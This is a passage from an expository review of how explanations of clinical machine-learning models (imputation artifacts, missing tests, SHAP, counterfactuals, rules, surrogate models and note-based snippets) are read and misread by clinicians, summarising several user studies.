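Developers often fill gaps in patients' records with estimates before training a model, a step known as imputation. The simplest estimate is the average of the measured values. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can affect a model that predicts death in intensive care. One input was the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. It was missing for 60 percent of patients, mostly because clinicians had judged from a quick fingertip test that the patient's oxygen level was good, and so had not measured the ratio. In the dataset, all of these patients were given the average, about 323.

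These patients were relatively healthy, so the model learned that risk is much lower at a ratio of about 323 than on either side. A feature list for one of them might read "P/F ratio 323: lowers risk", and a clinician would assume that somebody had measured it. By contrast, a heart rate of zero, the code for a missing value in the pneumonia data, would look wrong to a nurse. The filled-in ratios also cause the model to underestimate risk for patients whose true ratio is about 323, which endangers them.

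Two more sophisticated methods, which estimate a missing value from the patient's other data, did no better. They filled in ratios well below the healthy level these patients probably had, which distorted the model over a wider range of values. Chen and colleagues found these problems in graphs of each feature's effect, like those for the pneumonia model, but a list of feature effects for one patient does not show the dip.

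The scores also depend on how missing values are filled in. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) cites a comparison by Vo and colleagues, who found that Shapley values on real datasets differed strongly when they changed how those values were handled.

Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, measured how much credit explanations give to tests that a patient never had. The study used complete data from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment. Kamalov hid every combination of four inputs (brain MRI, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid tests and genotype) and predicted who would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years, using five methods of handling the missing data. With a sample of training patients as the baseline, the hidden inputs received 12 to 23 percent of the total attribution, and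 28 to 45 percent when all four were missing. The share was lowest for the method that added a flag for missing values and highest for the one that averaged over many estimated values.

The choice of reference mattered here, as it did for troponin. When Kamalov filled gaps with averages and used the sample of patients as the reference, the hidden inputs received 18 percent of the attribution. With an average patient as the reference, they received none, because the filled-in values were identical to the reference values.

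Kamalov calls this credit "phantom attribution" and assumes that a faithful explanation gives no credit to an unmeasured test. This assumption is too strict for the troponin model, which uses the fact that a test is missing, so scoring the missing test at zero would hide the reason for the model's low estimate. Kamalov concedes that the measure combines credit for invented values with credit for a test being missing, and that the study cannot separate the two.

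Some models do not use invented values for missing inputs. One version of the dementia risk score in *ITU-DESC* (2026) leaves the gaps in place and uses software that can process them. A display for such a model can therefore label a missing input "not measured".

### Showing absent items

The most direct remedy is to list the missing test, as in "no troponin test ordered: lowers risk". A clinician can check this entry without knowing any machine learning, because they usually know why there was no test. If the patient arrived ten minutes ago, nobody has had time to order one, and the clinician can see that the low estimate has little basis. If a cardiologist examined the patient and decided against the test, lowering the estimate makes more sense.

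An entry for a missing test needs careful wording, because a hurried reader might take it as a reason not to test. Agniel and colleagues note that a clinician would not delay a test to improve a patient's chance of survival. Most patients have had only a small fraction of the tests a hospital offers, so to save space the display should include a missing test only if its absence substantially affects the prediction. Designers of software that retrieves supporting passages from notes must similarly decide whether to show questions for which it finds no answer. If the software omits them, the reader cannot tell that it searched for an answer.

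A list can end with a line giving the total contribution of the features below the cut-off. In the troponin example, that line would read −1.1, outweighing the two listed findings combined, and would show the reader that something important is missing. A single total can hide large effects that cancel out, so it would be safer to give separate totals for the features that raise the risk and those that lower it.

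Grouping related features also helps. Suppose a list shows five items that each score 0.5 and leaves out creatinine, urea and urine output, which score 0.3 each. All three reflect kidney function and together they score 0.9, so a single entry for kidney function would come first.

### Naming the inputs that were unavailable

The clinicians interviewed by Tonekaboni and colleagues wanted to know what information a model lacked. Some of the missing information is the same for every patient, so developers can list it once. If they state that the model never uses nurses' notes or anything said at the bedside, a physician who has just heard about a patient's chest pain will know that the score does not account for it.

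It is harder to say how far the physician should then adjust the estimate. Chest pain may have raised the patient's heart rate, which is one of the model's inputs, so adding the full weight of the symptom would count part of it twice. Knowing which inputs the model lacks does not settle the size of the adjustment, but it keeps the physician from assuming that chest pain was one of the inputs.

Other inputs are missing only for some patients. Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024), in *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*, asked staff at French trauma centers about a model that predicts shock caused by blood loss, in a case where one of the patient's values was missing. When the survey offered the average hemoglobin level as a substitute, almost all of the 23 people who answered said it did not influence their decision. One respondent wanted the display to mark filled-in values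 clearly, ideally with their uncertainty, so that clinicians could compare the predictions with and without them. Only 20 of the 55 respondents completed the survey, and they described what they would do rather than using the model on real patients. But marking filled-in values is easy, and it would have shown that the P/F ratio was one of them.

A bare label such as "troponin: unavailable" can still mislead. The reader may assume that the model ignored troponin, which would give an estimate of 23 percent, when the missing result lowered it to 9 percent. The label should also state how the missing result changed the estimate.

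Kamalov tested a version of this remedy in written reports. Four language models turned the predictions and attribution scores into short texts for memory-clinic physicians. Three small open models acknowledged missing tests 48 percent of the time when the prompt did not name them and 88 percent of the time when it did. Naming them also reduced claims that cited a missing test as evidence from about 2 percent of claims about tests to 0.1 percent, but it led the smallest model to wrongly report available data as missing in 1.8 percent of its reports. An automatic check found no such errors with a fixed template that had a field for unavailable tests.

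The reports' predictions of whether a missing test would change the estimate were much less accurate. Kamalov checked these predictions by restoring the hidden result and rerunning the prediction model, counting a shift of at least 10 percentage points as a change. The three open models were right only 27 to 41 percent of the time. Some reports stated that an amyloid scan was unlikely to matter because its attribution score was small, but that score was for the stand-in used in place of the scan result. When software checked each claim against the rerun and sent errors back for correction, accuracy rose to 69 percent for the open models and 99.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger commercial model.

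A hospital does not have the hidden result, but it can run the model with several possible results to see how the estimate might change. This would not show whether the patient needs the test. Kamalov's participants had also joined a research program in which scans depended partly on the study phase, the site and consent. In a hospital, where clinicians order tests because they suspect a problem, rerunning the model with a made-up result can go wrong in the same way as the troponin model. Kamalov did not test whether any of the reports helped physicians make better decisions.

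### Comparing the patient with a typical one

A comparison can reveal that a patient is missing a test, but only if the typical patient has had it. Kamalov recommends a sample of training patients as the default reference, and advises researchers to state which reference they used. Using such a sample avoids scores that are zero by construction, but a missing test may still be hard to notice. If most patients in the sample have not had the test either, its score shrinks, as it did to −0.22 in the troponin example.

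Developers who want missing tests to stand out could use a reference patient with a normal result for every test. However, hardly any real patient has had every test, so the model's output for the reference patient may be unreliable.

It may be simpler to change one input and show the new estimate, such as "with a normal troponin result, the risk would be 23 percent". A clinician can read this without knowing what a reference patient is. They will probably ask why a normal result would make the risk higher, so the display would have to include an explanation that the order itself raises the model's estimate, because it is a sign that a doctor was worried.

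## Explanations that reveal more of the model and the knowledge needed to read them

Most explanations that reveal more than a short feature list can mislead a reader who doesn't know how the model works. The new estimate for a normal troponin result, for example, could mislead such a reader. The table lists seven kinds of explanation, very roughly in order of how much of the model they can reveal.

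| Explanation | A fault it could expose | What its reader must understand |
|---|---|---|
| All attribution scores, with their scale | The model relies almost entirely on one feature | Log-odds and the reference patient |
| Effect curves and interaction terms | Risk dips or jumps at a filled-in value | An average effect may differ from the effect in this patient |
| Counterfactual explanation | An irrelevant detail changes the result | Changing an input is different from treating the patient |
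| Rule-based explanation | The model ignores findings that should matter | The conditions are enough for the result, but other conditions may be too |
| Simple model trained to imitate a complex one | A word wrongly raises the risk in every note | The imitation can differ from the original |
| Influential training cases | Staff recorded the wrong outcome for a past patient | An influential case need not resemble this patient |
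| Internal representations | The network works out a patient's age from a radiograph | A network can hold information without using it |

### Every score, with its scale

A display can show all the attribution scores, their unit and the reference patient. A reader could then see, for example, that the pneumonia model described earlier relied almost entirely on age.

The reader has to understand log-odds to judge the size of a score. A score of 0.9 raises a 5 percent risk to 11 percent, but a 50 percent risk to 71 percent. Developers can convert the scores to percentage points, but then the same finding gets different scores in different patients, even if the model simply adds up its evidence.

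An explanation may also contain too many scores to read. Integrated Gradients scores every feature at every time point, so one day of hourly values would produce 1,320 scores for the 55 features in Brown and colleagues' deterioration model.

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany, twelve of them cardiologists, about a prototype that predicts acute worsening of heart failure from seven blood values. Everyone saw a bar chart of SHAP values for the same patient. One cardiologist with 25 years of experience said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." Seven of the 15 were unsure about something in the chart or misunderstood it. The axis labels and units often caused difficulty, which a brief explanation resolved.

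### Effect curves and interaction terms

An effect curve shows how the prediction changes as one feature changes, as in the graphs of Caruana's pneumonia model. For models not built from such curves, software can estimate the curve by setting the feature to one value after another in many patients' records and averaging the predictions at each value. The curve would show, for instance, whether predicted risk also rises when potassium is high.

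However, averaging can hide interactions. Models A and B gave the same risk and the same feature list for a patient with high lactate and fast breathing. In Model A, high lactate raises the log-odds by 2.1 in patients who breathe fast and by 1.2 in the others. If half of a hospital's patients breathe fast, the average is 1.65. In Model B, high lactate raises the log-odds by 1.65 for everyone, so its average effect is the same in both models.

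Disclosing the interaction term would distinguish the two models. Model A's explanation would include the entry "high lactate and fast breathing together: +0.9", and Model B's would not. A reader who understands interactions can work out that if this patient's breathing settles, Model A's log-odds will fall by 1.7, because the 0.8 for fast breathing and the 0.9 for the combination both disappear. Model B's log-odds will fall by only 1.25.

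A reader who doesn't know about log-odds could easily take the +0.9 in the same entry to mean nine percentage points, when it multiplies the odds by about 2.5. They might also think that the two findings add separate amounts of risk in Model B, which has no interaction term. But from a starting risk of 5 percent, fast breathing alone adds about 10 percentage points, high lactate alone adds 16, and the two together add 43. The effects add up in log-odds, and the same increase in log-odds raises risk more near 50 percent than near 5 percent.

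The number of possible interactions also grows quickly. A model with 31 features has 465 possible pairs, so developers usually have to choose which to show. Testing one feature at a time is a poor way to choose, a limitation that Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in their own method in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*. Suppose a model raises an alarm only when lactate is high and breathing is fast, and the patient has high lactate but breathes normally. Removing the lactate result changes nothing, so it gets a score of zero. A nurse might conclude that lactate doesn't matter, but it will if the patient starts to breathe fast. Kyrimi and colleagues accepted this risk because testing every combination takes too long in an emergency.

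### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the patient's data for which the model would give a different output. Brown and colleagues used software that searches for the fewest features it can replace with another patient's values to bring the predicted risk below the 95th percentile. In their example, it lowered the heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen supply, and raised the blood pressure. Their counterfactuals changed three to five features.

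Counterfactuals can show the difference between Models A and B without log-odds. If the patient's lactate were normal, the risk would be 10 percent under Model A and 15 percent under Model B. But some displays show only which change would stop the alarm. With an alarm threshold of 20 percent, normal lactate would stop it under both models, so the two explanations would be identical. Normal breathing would stop it only under Model A, so whether the reader can tell the models apart depends on which counterfactual the software shows. A clinician interviewed for *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) asked why one should look at a particular counterfactual when there are endless others.

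Haas and colleagues showed their participants a table of three counterfactuals for the heart-failure patient. The interviewers had briefly explained how to read it, but six of the 15 participants still read the rows as a time series, as if the patient's blood values had changed from one row to the next. This is a serious misreading because readers could mistake hypothetical values for a record of the patient's improvement or decline.

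Clinicians may also mistake the changes for treatment advice. One cardiologist thought the table showed "which therapeutic paths we should pursue to lower the patient's risk". Another warned that it might prompt someone to give a transfusion to raise the patient's hemoglobin, which would be the wrong step. The model had learned only that patients with higher hemoglobin were less likely to be in acute heart failure. It had no information about the effect of raising a patient's hemoglobin.

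Medical knowledge helped with some of the problems. The cardiologist who warned about transfusions also objected to a sodium level of 155 as "incompatible with life". Such a value may result from a fault in the search for counterfactuals rather than in the model.

The same cardiologist noticed that raising hemoglobin reduced the predicted risk more than lowering NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, and called this academically interesting. It could also have been a warning sign. The pattern may have arisen by chance, since the researchers had only 173 observations for building and testing the model, which they consider unfit for clinical use. Or the software may have changed hemoglobin by a larger amount. To tell which, a reader would need to know that small training sets can produce chance patterns and how the software chose the values.

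### Rule-based explanations

A rule-based explanation gives a set of conditions that keep the model's output the same as long as they hold. Anchors software finds such rules by varying the patient's other data and checking whether the output stays on the same side of a threshold. One rule in the study by Brown and colleagues had four conditions: lactate above 1.4, oxygen supply above the 21 percent in ordinary air, more than 20 breaths a minute, and a heart rate above 92. While these held, changes to other data were unlikely to move the patient out of the high-risk group.

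With the alarm threshold at 20 percent, the rule for Model A would be "high lactate and fast breathing", while the rule for Model B would be only "high lactate". A clinician can see this difference without any mathematics. The difference would disappear if the hospital raised the threshold to 25 percent, because both rules would then require both findings.

The reader has to understand that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A patient with a heart rate of 91 does not meet the rule above but may still be at high risk for other reasons.

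A short rule can reveal a lot about a model. If "age 80 or over" were enough for a model to diagnose pneumonia, hardly anything in the examination or the blood tests could change its output. But clinicians may not read a short rule this way. Haas and colleagues showed 15 participants a rule with only two blood values, and ten thought it too simple. One said, "I already knew that. I don't need the AI to restate it."

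These participants judged the rule as a description of the patient, and it added little. But it also showed that, once these two blood values were given, the other five could rarely bring the model's predicted risk below 67 percent. Someone checking the model might want to know whether that was reasonable.

### Models that imitate other models

A person can also read a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. In 2021, Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained 8,922 linear models to imitate a neural network. Training an imitation requires only the complex model's inputs and outputs, so the approach also works for a commercial product whose maker keeps the details secret. A hospital could in principle imitate the Epic index this way.

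The imitation's linear models, trained on the network's outputs, had a correlation of 0.79 with the network, compared with −0.20 for linear models trained on the true codes. The imitation's AUC for predicting the true codes was 0.90, close to the network's 0.91. But when each model picked the eight most likely codes for a discharge summary, 48 percent of the imitation's choices were correct, compared with 70 percent of the network's.

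Wood-Doughty and colleagues note that some critics of post-hoc explanations might prefer to discard the network and use its imitation for the predictions as well as the explanations. The explanations would then be faithful by design, but many more of the suggested codes would be wrong.

The researchers also compared how plausible the explanations were. They took the 14-word passage that each model weighted most heavily in each of 99 discharge summaries. To judge these passages in place of a clinician, they trained a classifier on a clinician's ratings of other models' passages from an earlier study. The classifier rated 65 of the imitation's passages as informative, compared with 48 of those selected by the network's attention weights.

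This is weak evidence that the imitation's explanations were more plausible. No clinician read the imitation's passages, and the classifier agreed with the clinician only 67 percent of the time on passages it had not seen. When the researchers allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the likely ranges overlapped, at 39 to 59 for the imitation and 34 to 52 for the network.

A linear imitation also can't represent interactions. If all four combinations of findings were equally common, a linear imitation of Model A would add 1.65 for high lactate and 1.25 for fast breathing, as Model B does. It would put the risk for a patient with both findings at 42 percent instead of 47.5. Wood-Doughty and colleagues therefore suggest checking that the imitation and the original model agree on a prediction before using the imitation to explain it, which readers can do only if they know there are two models.

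An imitation can also cover just one patient and similar ones. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) used AraucanaXAI, which trains a small decision tree on the original model's outputs for cases close to the patient's. The tree agreed with the model in 48 of 50 cases. In the other two, its explanation supported the opposite prediction.

### Training cases and internal representations

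Some software estimates how much each past patient's record affected a prediction by calculating how the prediction would change without that record in the training data. This can expose errors that no description of the present patient would reveal. For example, a model might underestimate the risk of sepsis because staff had recorded sepsis as something else in several similar patients.

The most influential records may belong to patients who look different from the patient being assessed, and each may have had very little effect. Brown and colleagues trained their model on 284,302 admissions, so removing any one of them would hardly change a prediction. A clinician who sees five influential cases may wrongly think that the model based its prediction on them.

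In most models, the training cases affect predictions only indirectly, but some models compare each new case with them. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, studies one that estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound scan. The model matches parts of the scan with parts of training images, and the explanation shows the matches. A sonographer might reason similarly, thinking that a fetus looks like a 30-week fetus they have seen before. But the model compares the numbers it uses to represent each part of an image, so it may treat two parts as similar when a sonographer sees no resemblance.

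Researchers can also study such numbers directly. For example, they can compare a network's internal numbers for radiographs that show low bone density with those for radiographs that don't. If the numbers differ consistently, the network has information about bone density. To find out whether it uses that information to diagnose pneumonia, researchers have to change the numbers and see whether the diagnosis changes.

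As Nicolson and colleagues point out, these methods typically require people to choose and label the concepts in advance. This makes the methods better for testing a suspected fault than for finding one that nobody suspects. Other methods first look for patterns in the numbers, which people then name, so the reader has to know how well each name fits its pattern.

### Which explanations clinicians prefer

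Kyrimi and colleagues tested an explanation with three levels of detail on 16 clinicians. It came from a Bayesian network, a model that links variables by probabilities, which predicted whether an injured patient's blood would fail to clot. The levels were:

1. the findings that supported or contradicted the prediction;
2. what the findings implied about two unmeasured factors, the severity of the injuries and the supply of oxygen to the tissues;
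3. how each finding affected each of those factors.

The clinicians liked the first level, but found the third too complicated. One wrote, "Level 1: useful brief explanation, level 3: too wordy".

At the third level, some findings were said to "partially support" a conclusion, which clinicians also found unclear. Injury severity had more than two categories, and the phrase meant that a finding made some of them more likely in the expected way but not others. One clinician asked why blood in the chest was "very important" at the first level but only partially supporting at the third. The labels did not conflict, because the first concerned clotting and the second concerned the severity of the injuries, but the clinician would have had to follow the structure of the network to see this.

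Bergomi and colleagues also included a Bayesian network in their study, in which ten clinicians in Pavia judged whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. Researchers usually describe Bayesian networks as interpretable by design, but the clinicians rated this one as less understandable and less helpful than SHAP or the decision tree, both of which explained a different, more complex model.

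SHAP was the overall favourite. Infectious-disease specialists chose it in 72 percent of their cases, while emergency physicians chose it in 44 percent and the tree in 36 percent. One emergency physician said the tree resembled the flowcharts they already had in mind, so familiarity may matter as much as simplicity.

The cardiovascular professionals had similar preferences. Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first, and ten ranked the rule last. Eight wanted a combination of explanations, and one suggested showing the SHAP chart by default and the counterfactuals when the user clicks for them.

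Brown and colleagues asked 39 nurses and physicians how much detail they wanted. Thirty (77 percent) preferred the top few features to all of them, and 32 of the 38 who answered preferred a short list of conditions to a full rule. However, the study's displays had shown only five to seven features, so the participants had not seen the full list they rejected. Eighteen wanted several kinds of explanation together, so they were not against more information in general. The clinicians in Hou and Wang's survey also tended to want more information.

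These studies consistently found a preference for short explanations, but that is weak evidence about what clinicians understand. Brown and colleagues asked participants to rate their own understanding on a scale from −2 to +2, but did not test whether they had read the explanations correctly. The average ratings were 0.88 for attribution scores, 0.67 for counterfactuals and 0.66 for rules. Participants who already trusted clinical machine learning gave higher ratings, by about a third of a point for each extra point of trust, so the ratings may partly reflect their attitude to the technology.

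Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians, most of whom preferred feature scores. One said "you don't need to be a professional" to understand them, but another distrusted their simplicity and asked, "is it really then that simple?" Röber and colleagues worry that such scores can give a false sense of understanding, especially when they match what the reader already expected.

### What clinicians do with fuller explanations

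Trust, understanding, usefulness and preference were all self-reported in these studies. The study by Brown and colleagues also had one measure of behaviour: participants ranked the five features they considered most important for a patient, and could change the ranking after each explanation. On average, they moved 0.81 features after seeing attribution scores, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. The explanations therefore had some influence, but there was no correct ranking against which to judge whether the changes were improvements.

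Kyrimi and colleagues compared clinicians' judgements with and without the three-level explanation. For patients whose blood failed to clot, clinicians who saw the explanation gave higher estimates of the risk than those who saw only the prediction. For the other patients, there was no detectable difference. The explanation made no detectable difference to trust, and clinicians' planned actions stayed the same. Every prediction in the study was correct, so the study couldn't test whether a fuller explanation helps clinicians notice a wrong one.

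In the study by Bergomi and colleagues, half of the predictions each clinician saw were wrong, but the clinicians agreed with 86 percent of all the predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted 72 percent of the wrong ones. They made these judgments after seeing three explanations of each case, including the decision tree and the Bayesian network.

This doesn't prove that the explanations caused the agreement, because nobody judged the cases without them. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been debatable. Still, these clinicians did not reject most of the wrong predictions, even with three kinds of explanation.

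Nicolson and colleagues measured accuracy directly. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and its explanation. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 and then to 14.3. The last improvement could easily have been due to chance. The statistical test treated the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which can make a small improvement harder to detect.

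Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 percent, while another's fell from 97 to 69 percent. Some participants became more accurate and others less. Age, experience and prior opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit, although with ten participants only a strong relationship would have been detectable.

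Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved. But in the earlier experiment on sepsis doses, doctors' ratings of the explanations did not predict how far they followed the advice. A self-reported benefit may therefore be real in only some settings.

Most participants would have done better by copying the model, whose average error was only 9.4 days. Instead, they moved about two-thirds of the way from their own first estimate to the model's, with an average weight of advice of 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them. But sonographers do not normally estimate age by eye, and they may respond differently to advice on a familiar task.

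### Would brief training be enough?

One could reply that clinicians need only a short introduction to these explanations. They regularly learn to read new charts and devices, and some of the confusion in these studies was easy to clear up. A sentence or two was enough to explain the axis of the SHAP chart. Labelling the rows of the counterfactual table "imaginary patient 1", "imaginary patient 2" and so on might have kept people from reading them as a time series. Haas and colleagues conclude that clinicians need a practical rather than deeply technical understanding of the methods, and that too much instruction could become a burden.

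However, the participants in most of these studies had already received brief training. Haas and colleagues introduced each explanation before asking about it, but six people still misread the counterfactuals at first. Bergomi and colleagues showed everyone a video on how to interpret the three methods, but participants still rated the Bayesian network the least understandable. They suggest that the instruction may have been inadequate. None of these studies compared trained clinicians with untrained ones, so the training may have helped without being enough.

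Even people with far more technical training misread such explanations. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists examining a model that predicted people's incomes from census data. Each had a printed tutorial and either a set of effect curves or SHAP charts. The researchers had planted several faults. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10 percent of the high earners with the average, 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only four of the 11 found this fault, which is the same kind as the filled-in oxygen ratios in intensive care. Only one noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names.

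Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Participants tended to favour deploying the model even when they noticed something suspicious, and even when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense. More experienced data scientists were less likely to do so.

The comparison with clinicians is imperfect. The data scientists were not experts on incomes, and a physician might recognise an odd curve for potassium that the data scientists would miss. But to suspect that a spike at the average age comes from missing ages, the physician would also have to know that developers fill in missing values with the average.

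Readers can learn what an axis or a table row means in minutes, and developers can put much of that information on the display. Recognising a fault is harder, because the reader needs to know what faults models tend to have and what each looks like in an explanation. The results for experienced data scientists suggest that practice helps, but a video or a leaflet provides very little practice.

More detail can also make errors harder to notice. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which too much information about how a model works could lead people to follow it when it was wrong. The time needed to read an explanation is another limit. In the Pavia study, two clinicians who thought aloud as they worked spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 on a decision tree. They agreed with 90 percent of the predictions, although half were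 wrong.

To test brief training directly, researchers could give it to a random half of a group of clinicians and then ask everyone questions with right answers. For example, they could show the clinicians the scores and interaction terms of Models A and B and ask which model's alarm would stop if the patient's breathing settled (Model A's). None of the studies of clinicians described here included such a question.

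## Explanations that add information in clinical language

Developers can try to describe more of the model in terms clinicians already know, instead of teaching clinicians to read technical explanations. The Queensland chart does this for a very small model. For models that read whole patient records, some developers have built the calculation from clinical statements, while others have left the model unchanged and added a prose translation of its output. Clinicians may find both equally easy to read, but only a statement used in the calculation is sure to have affected the prediction.

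### A risk calculated from statements in the notes

McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, present a model for intensive-care patients whose diagnosis is still uncertain. It estimates the risk that a patient will turn out to have cancer, pneumonia or pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). It works in four steps:

1. A language model, FLAN-T5-XXL from 2022, reads each of the patient's past notes and answers a set of yes-or-no questions about the three diagnoses and their risk factors, such as trouble swallowing or a history of smoking. A clinician chose the risk factors.
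2. Whenever the answer is yes, the language model writes a short passage of evidence, or snippet.
3. A smaller network, ClinicalBERT, gives each snippet a score for each diagnosis. A positive score raises the risk and a negative one lowers it.
4. The model averages the scores and adds the average to the log-odds of the disease's prevalence.

For one diagnosis, this gives

log-odds = ln(π / (1 − π)) + (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_E) / E

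where π is the prevalence in the training data, E is the number of snippets and s₁ to s_E are their scores. If the prevalence is 10 percent, the log-odds start at −2.2. Two snippets with scores of 2 and 1 have an average of 1.5, which brings the log-odds to −0.7 and the risk to 33 percent.

Physicians reason similarly when they start from how common a disease is and adjust for the findings. An average score of 1.5 multiplies the odds of the disease by about 4.5, much as a positive test result would. A hospital where only 2 percent of patients have the disease could change the starting point and keep the same scores, and the same two snippets would give a risk of 8 percent. This assumes that each piece of evidence means the same at both hospitals.

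The model has no interaction terms between snippets, so a snippet's score divided by E is exactly what it added to the log-odds, and no separate method such as SHAP or LIME has to estimate it. The explanation is therefore faithful from the snippets to the risk. It doesn't cover the earlier steps, so a reader can't see why the language model wrote a particular snippet or why ClinicalBERT gave it a 2 rather than a 1.

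To train the model, the researchers needed to know when each diagnosis had become certain, because there is nothing to predict once the notes contain "confirmed pneumonia". They had the language model search later notes for confident diagnoses. An early version sometimes recorded pneumonia from notes in which it had been ruled out, so they changed the instructions. Clinicians then judged about 80 percent or more of the extracted diagnoses to be correct.

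### What four clinicians thought of the snippets

A long record can produce more snippets than anyone has time to read, so the display starts with those with the highest average squared score across the three diagnoses. Squaring favours evidence that bears strongly on one diagnosis, so a snippet that scores 2 for pneumonia and 0 for the others comes before one that scores 1 for all three. Strong evidence against a diagnosis also ranks higher.

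Four clinicians who co-authored the paper tested the model and two variants on 24 cases. They first spent about three minutes with a patient's chart and judged how likely each diagnosis was, then read and rated the top snippets.

| Version | Snippets rated useful or very useful |
|---|---|
| Snippets written by the language model, ranked by score | 38% |
| The same kind of snippets, ranked by the language model's confidence in its text | 24% |
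| Sentences copied from the notes, ranked by score | 26% |

Both the rewriting and the ranking seem to have helped, but the clinicians rated only 53 to 56 snippets per version and disagreed with one another. One found 31 percent of the full model's snippets useful and 5 percent of those ranked by confidence. Another found more of the confidence-ranked snippets useful, 50 percent compared with 36 percent, based on six snippets.

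Writing snippets instead of copying sentences introduces errors. A clinician compared 42 reworded snippets with the original notes and found five hallucinations (statements the notes did not support), two of which were only partly wrong. One snippet listed a bleeding colon lesion, although according to the note the lesion was no longer there. Another changed "R/O" (rule out) sepsis to a history of sepsis.

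In the earlier ratings, clinicians had called three of these five snippets useful and marked four as remembered from the chart. McInerney and colleagues suspect that the statements had been true of the patient at some other time. The clinicians had been reading quickly, the instructions discouraged them from going back to the notes, and false statements in good clinical English had fitted what they knew of the patient.

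In seven cases, the evidence changed a clinician's estimate of how likely a diagnosis was. Only two changes were towards a diagnosis that the language model later found in the patient's record, and both came from the variant ranked by confidence. The other five may not be mistakes. One clinician raised cancer from "unlikely" to "very likely" after reading a snippet about a past diagnosis of CLL, a form of leukaemia. The CLL apparently did not appear in the later notes as a new confident diagnosis.

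The snippets also made the predictions less accurate. The AUC was 0.73 with snippets and 0.80 when the same kind of additive model used every sentence in the notes. A conventional neural network that read the full notes also reached 0.80, so adding up separate scores barely reduced accuracy. The drop came from replacing the notes with the language model's selection.

### Absent findings and diluted evidence

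When the language model answers no to a question, the model drops that question from the calculation. An absent finding therefore has no score of its own, although absences can be decisive, as described earlier. If one patient's notes rule out fever, trouble swallowing and smoking, and another patient's notes never mention them, neither patient gets a snippet from those questions. Some negative findings do appear in longer snippets, such as one in the study that reported extensive consolidation in the right lung and a clear left lung.

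Averaging also lets an irrelevant snippet lower the risk. Suppose the patient with scores of 2 and 1 has a third snippet, an irrelevant remark with a score of 0. The average falls from 1.5 to 1, and the risk falls from 33 percent to 23. Most clinicians would expect an irrelevant remark to leave the risk unchanged. If the model added the scores instead, the first two snippets would give a risk of 69 percent and the third would make no difference. But a finding would count again each time staff copied it into the next day's note. The researchers tried both methods and found that averaging worked better, because the amount of evidence varied so much between patients.

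The display also shows a risk beside each snippet, calculated as if that snippet were the only one. At 10 percent prevalence, it would show 45 percent beside a snippet with a score of 2. But if the patient has 19 other snippets that all score 0, this one raises the risk only from 10 percent to 11. A clinician who reads "45 percent" next to a plain sentence about the patient's cough has no reason to suspect that the sentence had so little effect on the prediction.

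McInerney and colleagues noticed that the individual snippets' scores looked too large. They thought the model might be giving strong snippets extra weight to compensate for those that contributed nothing, or that the ranking might be bringing extreme scores to the top. They told the clinicians to judge mainly whether each snippet moved the risk in the right direction. The clinicians therefore needed no special training to use the snippets' text, but they could not take the scores at face value.

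### Clinical concepts and guidelines

A model can keep the "no" answers if it treats each question as a feature. McInerney and colleagues contrast their model with this design, in which the language model answers "does the patient have a fever?" with a number and a logistic regression multiplies that number by a coefficient. An absent fever has a value, so it can lower a patient's predicted risk below a typical patient's. The coefficients are the same for everyone, so a hospital could print the whole model on a page or two.

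The drawback is that every fever counts the same, because a single number leaves out details such as whether the fever began after surgery or is already falling. ClinicalBERT can take these details into account when they appear in a snippet. The clinician can check the number against the patient, but has to assume that it measures only fever. If the language model gives higher values to patients whose doctors sound worried in the notes, the number will partly reflect that worry.

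Explanations in specialists' own terms have had some success with images. In *Dermatologist like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on patients with and without the disease) was 2.8 percentage points higher with explained advice than with a standard AI system's advice. The gain is modest, but many studies do not measure whether explained advice improves on advice without explanations.

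An explanation can also connect the prediction to a guideline. QCancer, a British regression model for estimating cancer risk in general practice, gave one invented patient a 31.9 percent risk of cancer of the stomach or esophagus. British guidelines use a threshold of 3 percent for referring patients with suspected cancer. A doctor who sees the two numbers together can understand why the risk calls for action without knowing any machine learning, but the comparison doesn't show how QCancer arrived at 31.9 percent.

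A guideline is more useful for checking advice when it supplies a missing step in the reasoning, as the prescribing rules did in the antidepressant experiment. If a rule favours sedating drugs for insomnia, a psychiatrist can object that this patient sleeps well or that another rule matters more. But the rules help to check the model only if it followed them, and a developer could attach a suitable guideline to a recommendation that was reached another way.

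### Adding a clinical interpretation to SHAP

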